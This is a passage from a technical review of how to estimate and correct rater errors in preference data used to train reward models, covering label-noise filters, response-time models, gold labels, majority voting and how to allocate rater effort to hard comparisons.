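| Mean and variance, using the average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, using the 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
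| Categorical, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, using the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Estimating the spread didn't help by itself, since both versions did worse than the standard model when they used the average score. The improvement came from scoring each response by the bottom of its distribution, which penalizes responses that raters might strongly dislike. This makes sense when a wide spread means a response is helpful but harmful. A wide spread can also mean that raters struggled to check the response, but this experiment didn't test that case.

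The approach is still in use. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also starts by giving each response a bell curve with its own average and spread.

### When errors follow features of the items

Many methods for cleaning labels assume that errors are spread evenly. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when they aren't. A simulated rater used the true reward to compare movements of three simulated robots, and the researchers reversed 10–40% of the labels according to various rules. They focused on RIME, a leading method for removing noise from comparisons. RIME treats a label as correct if it is close to the current reward model's prediction, and reverses labels that strongly contradict the model.

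The table shows the final scores for one of the robots, HalfCheetah, averaged over five runs.

| Comparisons with reversed labels | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Similar movements | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Large difference in the force on the joints | 642 | 594 | 440 | 114 |
| Reward model scores them nearly equal | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
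| Similar movements, and scored nearly equal | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

The most damaging errors were on pairs that the reward model scored nearly equal. RIME can't detect these errors, because either label is plausible when the model's prediction is close to 50%. Random labels on such pairs would do little harm, but here every label was wrong and pushed the model in the wrong direction. This may also help explain why reversing the labels on the closest pairs did so much damage in Wu's experiment with HH-RLHF.

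The results for the other robots were less consistent. Li and colleagues emphasize that at 10% noise, feature-dependent errors were harder to handle than random ones in 20 of the 24 combinations of robot and noise type (83%). At 20% noise, in the same table, they were harder in only 11 of 24. Scores also varied greatly between runs, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

They also compared RIME with three methods that do not remove noise. RIME came first in 6% of cases for HalfCheetah, 37% for a walking robot and 44% for a four-legged one. If all four methods were equally good, each would come first 25% of the time. RIME therefore did badly on HalfCheetah but had a modest advantage on the other two robots.

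In another test, the raters were vision-language models, so the errors came from the raters themselves. The smallest model got 46% of its labels wrong when judging how well a program balanced a pole, yet the program still learned fairly well. With the same share of random errors, the program failed completely. The small model mostly confused images that looked alike, where choosing the wrong one does little harm. This supports the earlier argument that where errors occur matters more than how many there are. A larger model with 7% errors gave worse results than random errors at the same rate, but the researchers ran the larger models only once.

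### Leaving out labels that don't fit

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SelectiveRM, a method that decides which labels to leave out instead of estimating an error rate for each item. It works with labels on single responses, such as "good" or "bad", rather than comparisons.

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Here the method matches recorded labels to the reward model's predictions. Matching the label on response i to the prediction for response j costs

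cost = (distance between i and j in meaning)² + (mismatch between label i and prediction j)

A label is easy to match if similar responses have predicted scores close to it. Suppose a response is labeled "good", but the model predicts "bad" for it and for similar responses. SelectiveRM must then either accept the mismatch or match the label to a very different response, and both give a poor match. It can leave a set share of the labels unmatched, so it drops the ones that match worst and trains on the rest. It repeats this as the predictions change.

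With 20% of labels flipped, SelectiveRM's squared error on clean test labels was 0.063 on the HelpSteer dataset, compared with 0.083 for ordinary training and 0.066 for the best of 15 other methods. On two other datasets, its error was also well below that of ordinary training and slightly below that of the best other method. Language models trained with its rewards scored 1 to 5 percentage points higher on safety tests than those trained with an ordinary reward model.

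Pan and colleagues present the method as a solution for errors that depend on the item, but they describe the label flips in their experiments as occurring at fixed rates, sometimes with one rate for "good" labels and another for "bad" ones. These results therefore don't show how well the method handles errors concentrated on hard items.

#### Estimates of label noise

The researchers set the share of labels to leave out using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that are improbable according to a trained model. It flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 6% in UltraFeedback. They call these figures estimated noise ratios, but nobody checked whether the flagged labels were wrong. Some may be correct, since the model's predictions can be wrong.

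The difference between HH-RLHF and HelpSteer may also come partly from the type of label. HelpSteer's raters scored individual responses, while HH-RLHF's raters chose between two. The analysis covers 321,600 samples from HH-RLHF, about twice its number of comparisons, which suggests that each response was labeled separately, as "good" if the rater chose it and "bad" if not. In that case, the better of two poor answers would be labeled "good", and a model that saw it alone could flag the label even though the rater chose correctly.

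### What comparisons can't reveal

All these methods try to use raters' choices alone to learn both how good the responses are and how reliable the raters were, but those choices reveal only the product of β and the gap.

Suppose 62% of a very large group of raters prefer A to B. At least four explanations fit this result equally well.

| Explanation | True gap in A's favor | β | Shared bias toward A | Labels flipped |
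|---|---|---|---|---|
| The responses are close in quality | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| A is much better but hard to check | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| A is much better but many labels are reversed | 2 | 1 | 0 | 34% |
| B is better but raters overrate A | −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0% |

A developer should ignore the difference between A and B in the first case, strengthen it in the second and third, and reverse it in the fourth. More raters would measure the 62% more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

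*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this. Its model adds to each pair a default, which is a lean toward one response regardless of quality, so that

log-odds of choosing A = β · (true gap) + default

For any rewards and any values of β, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly, even if the rewards rank the responses in the reverse of their true order. If we assume that the defaults are all zero, we can tell from the choices which response in each pair is better, but not by how much, because a change in β can offset any change in the size of the gap. A larger network or a prior belief about the rewards doesn't solve the problem unless it restricts β or the defaults.

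Comparing more responses to a prompt doesn't help either if they all share the same noise, because the ambiguity that Khorasani and colleagues describe applies to all of them together.

Choices can sometimes show which of two comparisons is harder. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a study of random choice models, describes a condition under which three choice rates are enough to do this. The example of A, B and C satisfies a mirror image of that condition. B beats A more than half the time, so if majorities are right, B is better than A. A beats C 92% of the time, but B beats C only 69% of the time. B and C are further apart in quality than A and C, yet the preference between them is weaker, so they must be harder to compare. This reasoning requires accurate choice rates for all three pairs, which a dataset with one label per pair can't supply directly.

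#### What each method assumes

A method that separates reliability from quality therefore has to assume the missing information. FA-DPO assumes that label flips follow a simple formula based on six features. If length affects both the error rate and what people want, the method has to divide the effect of length between the two, and the labels contain little information about how to do so. The mean-and-variance model assumes bell-shaped errors centered on the true quality, which rules out bias shared across raters.

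*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every comparison its own reliability weight, w, which plays the role of 1 − ε. With as many weights as labels, the model could fit any dataset perfectly. To make an answer possible, the paper explicitly assumes that most comparisons are reliable and adds a penalty that limits low weights to the few labels that don't fit. This assumption is plausible for a dataset of everyday questions, but on a set of long proofs that mislead most raters, the labels that don't fit would be the correct ones.

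Developers can also collect comparisons with known answers, which measure reliability directly, or ask raters about the strength of their preferences. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose showing a rater two preferences, such as A over B and C over D, and asking which is stronger. Training then pushes the reward gap in the stronger pair above the gap in the weaker one.

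When the researchers derived these labels from UltraFeedback scores, one version of the method was about 8 percentage points more accurate on test pairs than the nearest alternative. When a language model supplied the labels, they tested a different version, and only the quality of the generated answers improved. No human raters took part. Even if people can answer such questions well, they can report only the gap they perceive. A rater who can't find the false step in a proof will call the preference weak, so the labels may not separate pairs that are hard to check from pairs that are close in quality.

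### How noise models discard correct labels

Most of these methods reduce a label's influence when it disagrees with the model. This works well on easy comparisons, where the model is usually right, but on hard ones the rater who disagrees with the model may be the only person who found the mistake.

Suppose a dataset has 800 easy comparisons and 200 hard ones. Raters are right 95% of the time on the easy comparisons. On the hard ones, a fluent but flawed answer misleads 60% of raters. A flexible model trained on all the labels will learn the majority choice for each kind of comparison, and a filter then removes every label that contradicts the model.

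| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels before filtering | 760 of 800 | 80 of 200 | 840 of 1,000 (84%) |
| Wrong labels removed | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Correct labels removed | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Correct labels after filtering | 760 of 760 | 0 of 120 | 760 of 880 (86%) |

The filter removes twice as many correct labels as wrong ones, yet the overall accuracy of the data rises. A developer who checked a random sample of labels before and after filtering would conclude that the filter had worked. If 60% of raters had been right on the hard comparisons, the same filter would have removed only wrong labels. The filter's effect on hard items depends on whether the majority is right, which the developer can't tell from the labels.

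SelectiveRM is vulnerable to this problem because it drops labels that conflict with those on similar responses. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes correct labels are more consistent than wrong ones, and say this assumption may fail in adversarial situations where errors imitate a real pattern. It can also fail without an adversary if raters share a shortcut, such as trusting confident answers.

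FA-DPO reduces the weight of labels gradually, but it reduces the weight of surprising labels most. Suppose a pair of long proofs gets an ε of 0.3 because of their length. If the model gave the rater's choice a probability p of 0.7, the label's weight falls by about half, from 0.30 to 0.145. If p was 0.1 because the rater found a mistake that the model had missed, the weight falls by almost nine tenths, from 0.90 to 0.11.

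Distributional preference learning keeps all the labels, but using its scores cautiously can have a similar effect. In the example of A, B and C, the 1st percentile of the score distribution is about −0.2 for A, −1.2 for C and −5.5 for B. The standard model ranked B second, but scoring by the 1st percentile would rank it last because raters find it hard to check, even though it is the best of the three.

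## Estimating rater error from known answers, repeats and response times

From raters' choices alone, a developer can estimate only the product of β and the quality gap, so explaining why raters split 62–38 on a pair takes other data. Developers usually use comparisons that have a gold label, comparisons that the same rater sees twice, and the time a rater takes to answer.

| Extra data | What it measures | What it misses |
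|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | Accuracy at each level of difficulty, including errors that raters share | Comparisons that have no gold label |
| The same comparison shown twice to one rater | The rater's consistency | Mistakes the rater makes both times |
| Response time | Possibly, how strong the preference felt | Whether the preference was right |

### Measuring β from known answers

A gold label by itself gives accuracy. To calculate β, the developer also has to know the size of the gap. Suppose a rater judges 100 pairs of long proofs, each with a known gap of 2, and gets 62 right. Then

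σ(2β) = 0.62, so β = ½ · log(0.62 / 0.38) ≈ 0.25

The 62% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and moving one standard error either way gives a β of roughly 0.14 to 0.35. If the reward model has learned a gap of 0.5 on another pair of proofs, dividing by β gives a true gap of 1.4 to 3.5. Reducing the standard error of β to 0.025 would take about 1,700 comparisons at this one level of difficulty.

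Known reward gaps are also hard to obtain, since a proof checker can establish that one proof is correct and another is not, but not that their rewards differ by 2. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues avoid this problem with a calibration phase, in which they choose the reward and tell participants to follow it. Participants guide or judge an agent that moves around a grid of colored squares, and the reward depends on the colors. The researchers find the β that makes the calibration feedback most probable, then use it to infer a reward they don't know.

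In simulations, β was fitted to 20 answers, five for each of four known rewards. When the simulated person was very noisy, the fitted β led to much better inferred rewards than the default of β = 1, and to nearly the same results as the true β.

They also tested seven people, who gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards. For each reward, they fitted β to the data from the other four. Fitting β helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, because people answered them almost perfectly. The study therefore supports measuring β where errors are common, but it didn't test this with hard comparisons.

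#### Why overestimating β does more harm

Ghosal and colleagues found that assuming too high a β hurt much more than assuming too low a one, and they prove three results that help explain why:

- If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward fits the answers as well as any other, whatever β the learner assumes.
- A higher assumed β makes the learner more confident in its conclusions.
- When the person does make a mistake, the probability that the learner's model assigns to that answer under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

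For example, suppose a learner is given the size of the difference between two responses, which is 2, but not which response is better. The rater's true β is 0.25, so the rater is right 62% of the time. The last column gives the average loss, calculated as in reward-model training.

| Assumed β | Learner's confidence in one answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the rater) | 50% | 0.69 |
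| 0.0625 (four times too low) | 53% | 0.68 |
| 0.25 (correct) | 62% | 0.66 |
| 1 (four times too high) | 88% | 0.88 |

Overestimating β by a factor of four is worse than ignoring the rater, whereas underestimating it by the same factor does almost no harm.

Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring toward a low β when a good estimate isn't available. This is sound advice for a learner that draws conclusions from a few answers and already has some idea of how large the gaps are. It doesn't suit a developer who divides fitted gaps by β, because a β that is too low exaggerates every gap, including those that exist only by chance.

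### Hidden benchmark items

In 2019, Scale AI was already using known answers to check the freelancers who compared summaries for OpenAI, as Ziegler and colleagues describe. Scale taught the task to a few trusted raters and had them label a large set of items. It kept the items on which several of them agreed as benchmarks, mixed these into the freelancers' ordinary work, and tracked how well each freelancer did on them. Scale stopped giving the work to freelancers who did badly. How often a freelancer saw a benchmark depended partly on how confident Scale was in that person's labels for the category.

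The checks had several weaknesses. All the benchmark summaries came from the starting model, so freelancers could learn to recognize them once training had changed the style of the other summaries. OpenAI was also training its models while the labels came in, so by the time Scale identified a poor rater, some of that person's labels might already have shaped the reward model. The checks didn't catch raters who just looked for copied sentences. They were also expensive, and in a short training run the labels used to find good raters could easily outnumber those used for training.

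Choosing benchmark items by agreement among trusted raters also biases the benchmark toward easy items. In the earlier example, raters are right 95% of the time on the easy half of the comparisons and 55% of the time on the hard half. Suppose three trusted raters, who are no more accurate than the others, label every comparison, and the company keeps those on which all three agree.

| | Easy | Hard |
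|---|---|---|
| Share of items on which all three agree | 86% | 26% |
| Share of the benchmark | 77% | 23% |
| Benchmark label is right | over 99% | 65% |
| A new rater matches the benchmark label | 95% | 51% |

A new rater of the same ability will score 85% on this benchmark, although their true accuracy on ordinary work is 75%. The benchmark is good at catching inattentive raters. To measure accuracy on hard items, the company would need gold labels from a better source, such as a test or a long expert review, and would have to report results separately by difficulty.

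### Items that nobody can check

Gold labels can exist for items that raters can't check. For example, a mathematician with a week to work can determine whether a proof is correct when a rater has to judge it in ten minutes. If the developer mixes such proofs into the rater's ordinary work, the rater's measured accuracy on them should hold for other proofs of the same kind, provided the rater has the same time and tools.

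It is much less clear that β carries over to items that nobody can check. In the earlier calculation of how raters use appearance, accuracy on misleading pairs fell gradually and then dropped from 84% to 16%. A developer with gold labels only for the easier pairs would probably expect accuracy to keep declining but not to fall below 50%, which no positive β can describe.

Ghosal and colleagues provide some evidence on this from simulated people with known biases. For short-sighted people, who undervalued later rewards, the fitted β stayed about the same from one reward to another, and using it improved the results. For optimists and pessimists, who misjudged how likely good outcomes were, the fitted β varied more between rewards, and fitting it brought no improvement. The task stayed the same and only the reward changed, which is a much smaller change than going from short answers to research-level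 proofs.

A stable β doesn't prove that the inferred reward is accurate either. With extremely short-sighted people, β barely changed between rewards and the formula fitted their behavior closely. The inferred reward was still worse than it would have been with a correct model of their bias, because too many different rewards explained the behavior equally well.

A developer can make gold labels for difficult material by planting errors in it, as *DeepFact* did with long reports. Raters may notice planted errors more easily than those of a model trained on raters' approval, so I would treat the measured accuracy as an upper estimate.

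### What repeated items show

Showing a rater the same comparison twice can help distinguish random error from differences in taste. Suppose 60% of all answers favor the shorter of two responses. It could be that 60% of raters always prefer the shorter one and 40% always prefer the longer one, or that every rater answers at random with a 60% chance of picking the shorter one. Two different raters agree 52% of the time in both cases, but the same rater's two answers match 100% of the time in the first case and only 52% in the second.

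Ziegler and colleagues had 5% of items labeled five times, each time by a different person, so those labels can't be used to make this distinction.

Repeats don't reveal mistakes that a rater makes every time. By the earlier formula for agreement between two raters, a rater who gives the same answer on 61% of repeats may be right either 73% or 27% of the time. Raters may also remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are. The developer can reduce this effect by waiting longer before the repeat and swapping the order of the two responses.

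#### Removing inconsistent raters

A developer might use repeats to find unreliable raters and drop their labels. The effect depends on which items the developer repeats. Consider three kinds of rater, where the hard comparisons pit a correct answer against a more fluent wrong one:

| Kind of rater | Right on easy items | Right on hard items | Consistent on easy items | Consistent on hard items |
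|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Trusts fluent answers | 95% | 10% | 91% | 82% |
| Tries to check | 95% | 65% | 91% | 55% |

Repeating easy items identifies the raters who guess. Repeating hard items also flags the raters who try to check the answers, while those who trust fluent answers score highest. If the developer then drops everyone who scores below 70%, only the raters with the worst judgment on hard items remain.

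A filter like this may change many majority labels. Such changes show that the choice of raters matters, but only gold labels can show whether the new labels are better.

#### Correcting many labels with a small trusted sample

Instead of removing raters, a developer can measure their average bias on a small random sample with gold labels and subtract it from the rest:

corrected average = (average of all ordinary labels) + (average of gold label minus ordinary label in the sample)

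Suppose the developer wants to know how often the more confident of two answers is better. Raters prefer the more confident answer in 70% of 10,000 comparisons. In a random sample of 200 with gold labels, they prefer it 25 percentage points more often than it is correct to, so the corrected estimate is 45%.

This removes the bias, but it reduces the number of gold labels needed only if the ordinary labels are fairly accurate. If raters are wrong on 10% of comparisons, mostly in favor of confident answers, combining the 200 gold labels with the ordinary ones gives about as precise an estimate as 500 gold labels alone. If raters are wrong on 39%, as they might be on long proofs, the combination is only as precise as 150 gold labels alone, so the developer would do better to ignore the ordinary labels or give them little weight. The correction also applies to an average, so it doesn't identify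 which of the other 9,800 labels are wrong. If it is averaged over easy and hard items, it will be too large for the easy ones and too small for the hard ones.

### Choice and time in the drift-diffusion model

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person choosing between options A and B gathers noisy evidence until there is enough to decide. The evidence starts at zero and drifts toward A or B at a rate v, the difference in value between the two options, while also moving up and down at random. The person picks A when the evidence reaches a threshold a, and B when it reaches −a. A more cautious person has a higher threshold, and so decides more slowly and makes fewer mistakes.

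The model gives a formula for the choice and one for the average decision time:

P(A over B) = σ(2av)

average decision time = a · tanh(av) / v, or a² when v = 0

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2a. With a threshold of 1, the two formulas give:

| Difference in value (v) | Chance of picking the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
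| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 0.25 |

As the difference increases from 0 to 0.5, the choices change a lot but response time hardly changes. Response time halves between 2 and 4, where the choices stay almost the same. Response times should therefore add the most information when preferences are clear and very little when they are close.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) confirms this in theory and in simulations. Its method codes each choice as +1 or −1 and divides the average choice by the average decision time, which equals v / a under the drift-diffusion model. The researchers fitted this model to each participant in three datasets of real human choices and response times, then simulated new answers from the fitted models. The test answers therefore came from the same model that the method assumes. In these simulations,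 using times as well as choices made a learning program less likely to pick the wrong option as a participant's favorite.

#### Reducing the effect of badly estimated times

A reward model rarely sees the same pair twice, so it can't average the times for each pair. It has to predict them, and an error in the predicted time carries over into the reward. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a loss function that makes this error much smaller. With choices again coded as Y = +1 or −1, T as the observed decision time, t as the predicted one, and r₀ as a rough first estimate of the reward gap r, the loss is the average of

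[Y − (T − t) · r₀ − r · t]²

Suppose the true gap is 1 and the true average time is 0.76, but the predicted time is 0.95. The simple method, which leaves out the middle term, estimates a gap of 0.80. If the first estimate r₀ was also 0.80, the new loss gives 0.96. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in r₀ and the predicted time, so it is small when both are moderate.

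For rewards that are a weighted sum of features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but grows much more slowly when response times are also used. They also tested the method on Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of AI-generated images and their prompts, with simulated choices and response times and an existing scoring model as the true reward. Using response times recovered the reward more accurately than using choices alone.

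#### Raters with different preferences

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to find the average preference of a group whose members disagree. Suppose 65% of raters prefer A by 1 and 35% prefer B by 3. On average the group prefers B by 0.4, yet with a decision threshold of 1, about 57% of the choices go to A. The raters who prefer B decide more than twice as fast, which makes their stronger preference detectable.

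Their method counts each choice as a vote for A or B and gives fast votes more weight. If all raters share the same threshold, the weighted average equals the group's true average preference, however much the raters differ and even if each answers only once. The method estimates the threshold mainly from the fastest answers, so accidental clicks could distort the estimate.

Echenique and colleagues tested this on simulated data and on human choices between rewards at different points in time. Their method did as well as one given the threshold, while the error of a method based on choices alone stopped shrinking as data increased. Assuming a common threshold is a serious limitation here, because it amounts to assuming that β is the same for every rater. The researchers note that the standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times yet. MultiPref, the dataset in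 which raters diverged on 39% of pairs, does record them.

### ResponseRank

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use response times without assuming an exact formula for them. Their method assumes only that, within a group of similar comparisons, faster answers tend to reflect stronger preferences. It works in three steps:

1. Sort the comparisons into groups in which times are comparable, such as those by the same rater.
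2. Rank the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest.
3. Train the reward model to give the chosen response a higher score in every comparison, and a larger lead in the faster ones.

For a group of two, let g₁ be the chosen response's lead in the faster comparison and g₂ its lead in the slower one. The training loss is minus the logarithm of

[e^g₁ / (e^g₁ + e^g₂ + 1)] · [e^g₂ / (e^g₂ + 1)]

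The loss is 0.72 if the lead is 2 in the faster comparison and 1 in the slower one, and 1.53 if the leads are swapped. If a group has only one comparison, the loss is the same as Bradley–Terry's.

#### Results on simulated times

In simulations with 50 training comparisons, ResponseRank matched the results of Bradley–Terry with 61–83% of the data. When a drift-diffusion model generated the answers, accuracy on new pairs rose only slightly, from 76.3% with Bradley–Terry to 77.7% with ResponseRank. The simulated raters worked at very different speeds, and when ResponseRank ranked all their times together, accuracy fell to 69.9%. Using raw response times without separating raters can therefore give worse results than not using them at all.

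#### Results on human times

Kaufmann and colleagues then trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on MultiPref, using one rater's label for each pair. They divided the comparisons by rater and into eight categories of text length, then ranked them in groups of at most two. As alternatives, they ranked comparisons at random, by whether the rater had called the preference slight or clear, or by how far the pair's four raters agreed. The table gives average scores over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the RewardBench test.

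| How the method ranked comparisons | Score |
|---|---|
| No ranking (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| At random | 47.7 |
| By response time | 47.2 |
| By stated strength | 53.2 |
| By agreement among four raters | 55.6 |

Real response times worked no better than random numbers, and using them scored more than 5 points lower than ignoring them. On test pairs from MultiPref itself, rankings by time and random rankings again did about equally well (72.4% and 72.2%). The recorded time covered much more than the choice, because raters also had to rate each response's qualities and explain their preference. Response times might still help in a simpler task where raters only click on the better response.

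Stated strength did slightly better than Bradley–Terry, but the difference could easily be chance. Agreement gave a clear improvement and matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement took four labels per pair, so reaching that score took almost three times as many labels.

### Why a slow answer is hard to interpret

The formulas above apply to decision time, but a computer records total time, which includes reading. Suppose a person reads 250 words a minute, then takes 5 seconds to decide if the preference is clear and 20 seconds if it is close. A clear choice between two 500-word answers takes 245 seconds, while a close choice between two 25-word answers takes 32 seconds. If longer total times are treated as signs of weaker preferences, the clear preference will look far weaker than the close one.

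Grouping answers by length is of limited help. In a group of answers of 450 to 550 words, reading time still varies by 48 seconds, while the difference between a clear and a close choice is only 15 seconds. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that for text, the time a person needs before starting to decide may depend on the text itself. In *PreferRead*, raters who disagreed about a pair read about 7% more slowly than raters who agreed, a difference that variation in reading time could easily hide.

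Confusion has a similar effect. A rater who can't follow one of two proofs may spend ten minutes on it, and a method that treats slow answers as weak preferences will then shrink the estimated gap between the proofs. If one proof is correct and the other is worthless, the method should widen the gap instead. Another rater may give up after one minute and guess, and the same method will treat the guess as a strong preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* warns that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourced work, where people's attention varies, and suggests using eye tracking to filter out bad data.

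Even a perfect record of decision times wouldn't distinguish close comparisons from ones that are hard to check. Suppose difficulty makes evidence build up at a quarter of the normal speed. A pair with a true gap of 2 then has a drift of 0.5. With a threshold of 1, the rater picks the better response 73% of the time and takes 0.92 units of time on average. An easily checked pair with a gap of 0.5 has the same drift, so its accuracy and average time are the same.

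Response times can separate caution from strength of preference. If raters split 73–27 on two pairs but take four times as long on the second, the model implies that their threshold was twice as high for that pair and that evidence built up half as fast. These estimates describe only what the raters perceived, which may be wrong. If most raters quickly and confidently choose a fluent proof with a false step, their response times will make the wrong label look especially trustworthy.

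## Spending more rater effort on hard comparisons

Repeated comparisons and response times help a developer decide how far to trust a label, but they don't make it more accurate. To improve accuracy, the developer has to put more effort into the comparisons that raters often get wrong. The developer can have more people judge each one, choose better-suited raters, give raters help from AI systems, or train models to write answers that are easier to check. Like noise filters, these methods should be judged by their accuracy on hard comparisons, not overall.

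### More raters per comparison

If raters make independent mistakes and are all equally accurate, majority votes have the following accuracy:

| Accuracy of each rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 9 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 84% | 95% | over 99% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% | 85% |
| 45% | 43% | 38% | 31% |

At 60% accuracy, three votes barely help, and at 45%, every extra pair of raters makes the label worse.

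A developer who knows only the average accuracy can't tell which row applies. Suppose raters average 60% because they are right 75% of the time on half the comparisons and 45% on the other half. A majority of nine is then right 66% of the time, a majority of 25 is right 65%, and a majority of 101 only 58%. As more votes are added, accuracy approaches 50%, which is below the 60% from a single rater.

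In practice, majority voting improves accuracy less than the formula predicts. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), crowd workers checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual workers' verdicts matched the gold labels 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of about five or six workers matched them 80.6% of the time. The majority would have reached about 90% if the workers' errors had been independent and the sentences equally hard. Some sentences must have misled most of the people who checked them, or left them close to guessing.

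*The Compliance Gap* (2026) reports an extreme case. Ten volunteers read the text of AI sessions and judged whether the system had really followed an instruction about how to work. Their majority vote identified none of the 15 compliant responses. The researchers had made the task difficult on purpose, and adding more readers can't make up for evidence missing from the text.

Giving each rater more time can help on comparisons where adding raters doesn't. In the earlier calculation of how raters use appearance, a rater with a reading error of 2 chose correctly on 16% of misleading pairs. If reading error is inversely proportional to the square root of reading time, four times as much time halves the error and raises accuracy to 84%. A majority vote of three raters with the normal amount of time would be right on 7% of these pairs. The square-root assumption is optimistic for a rater who lacks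 the necessary knowledge, but accuracy on these pairs still improves whenever extra reading makes raters rely less on appearance.

#### What the extra labels cost

Hard comparisons need many more labels even when raters share no bias. By the earlier formula, estimating a quality gap of 2 with a standard error of 0.25 takes about 150 labels when β is 1 and about 1,090, roughly seven times as many, when β is 0.25.

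The contrast is greater if the developer only needs to know which response is better. A majority vote of three raters is right at least 95% of the time when β is 1, but reaching that accuracy takes 43 raters when β is 0.25. Hard comparisons also take longer to judge. At an hour each, as in GDPval, 43 labels for a single pair would take a full working week of rater time.

### Choosing the prompt and the rater together

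A developer with a fixed budget can try to get more information from each label. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) gives each rater a separate reliability parameter β for each subject, so it can represent a lawyer who is reliable on contracts but unreliable on music. The method then selects which comparison to have labeled and which rater should label it.

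It treats the reward as a weighted sum of features of a response, and has to learn the weights. Write z for the difference between the features of the two responses. One label then contributes

information = β² · P · (1 − P) · z zᵀ

where P is the chance that the rater picks the better response. The method adds up these matrices and chooses the pair and rater that most increase the determinant of the total. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. After each answer, the method refits the reward and chooses again.

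Liu and colleagues prove that the most reliable rater isn't always the most informative. For a pair with a true gap of 2, the factor β² · P · (1 − P) takes these values:

| β | Information from one label |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 0.105 |
| 1.2 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 0.005 |

A rater with reliability β = 4 almost always picks the better response, whether the gap is 2 or 3, so the label reveals little about the size of the gap. Liu and colleagues conclude that legal questions shouldn't go only to lawyers. That advice matters little for hard comparisons, because a label's information about the gap rises with β until β times the gap reaches 2.4, and on a long proof with a gap of 2, most raters will be well below that point. Raising β from 0.25 to 0.5 there makes each label more than three times as informative. If the developer wants only the order of two responses,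 the most reliable rater is always the best choice.

In a simulation with 20 raters, five subjects and 1,000 labels, the error in the learned weights was 3.30 when raters and comparisons were both chosen at random, 2.16 when the method chose only the raters, 1.48 when it chose only the comparisons, and 1.25 when it chose both. Most of the benefit came from choosing the comparisons.

The theory assumes that the developer knows every β. For a test on real preferences, the researchers estimated β from the choices themselves, for 14 groups of raters and 22 topics. To do this, they set β to 1 for every group on one topic, which assumes all the groups are equally reliable on that topic. In further simulations, the method still worked when the researchers added random amounts to β, but they did not test the effect of overstating β specifically on hard subjects.

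They tested the resulting reward models on parts of RewardBench. With 5,000 labels, accuracy on three sets of general chat questions averaged 87% with the full method and 77% with random choices. On code in six programming languages, the averages were 59% and 55%, and guessing would give 50%. The method helped much less on code, which is harder to check, but the training data came from ordinary conversations and may have contained little code.

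### Dividing a budget by difficulty

Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, study a related problem. A company has unlimited AI predictions of how people will answer each survey question, but can afford only a fixed number of human answers. Each question has a difficulty A, the variance in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI predictions. The best number of human answers for a question is proportional to

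√(importance · A / cost per answer)

Suppose one question has a difficulty of 1 and another has a difficulty of 9, and both are equally important and cost the same to label. Out of 600 answers, the rule gives 150 to the easy question and 450 to the hard one, which lowers the total squared error by 20% compared with an even split. Giving the hard question too many answers can erase this gain, since a split in direct proportion to difficulty, 60 and 540, is no better than an even one.

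The method uses past surveys to predict A for new questions from their wording. On two large survey datasets, it reduced squared error by 11.4% and 10.5% compared with using only human answers, divided evenly among the questions. Most of the improvement came from moving human answers between questions. Knowing the true difficulties would have reduced the error by 14.5% and 17.1%.

Hard comparisons may not warrant extra labels if each label takes more time or money. If a comparison is nine times as difficult but also takes nine times as long, the rule gives it the same number of labels as an easy one. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) simulates a case in which harder questions cost more and matter less. An even split came within about 1% of the best possible result, and a method that learned the difficulties as it went did up to 7% worse than the even split.

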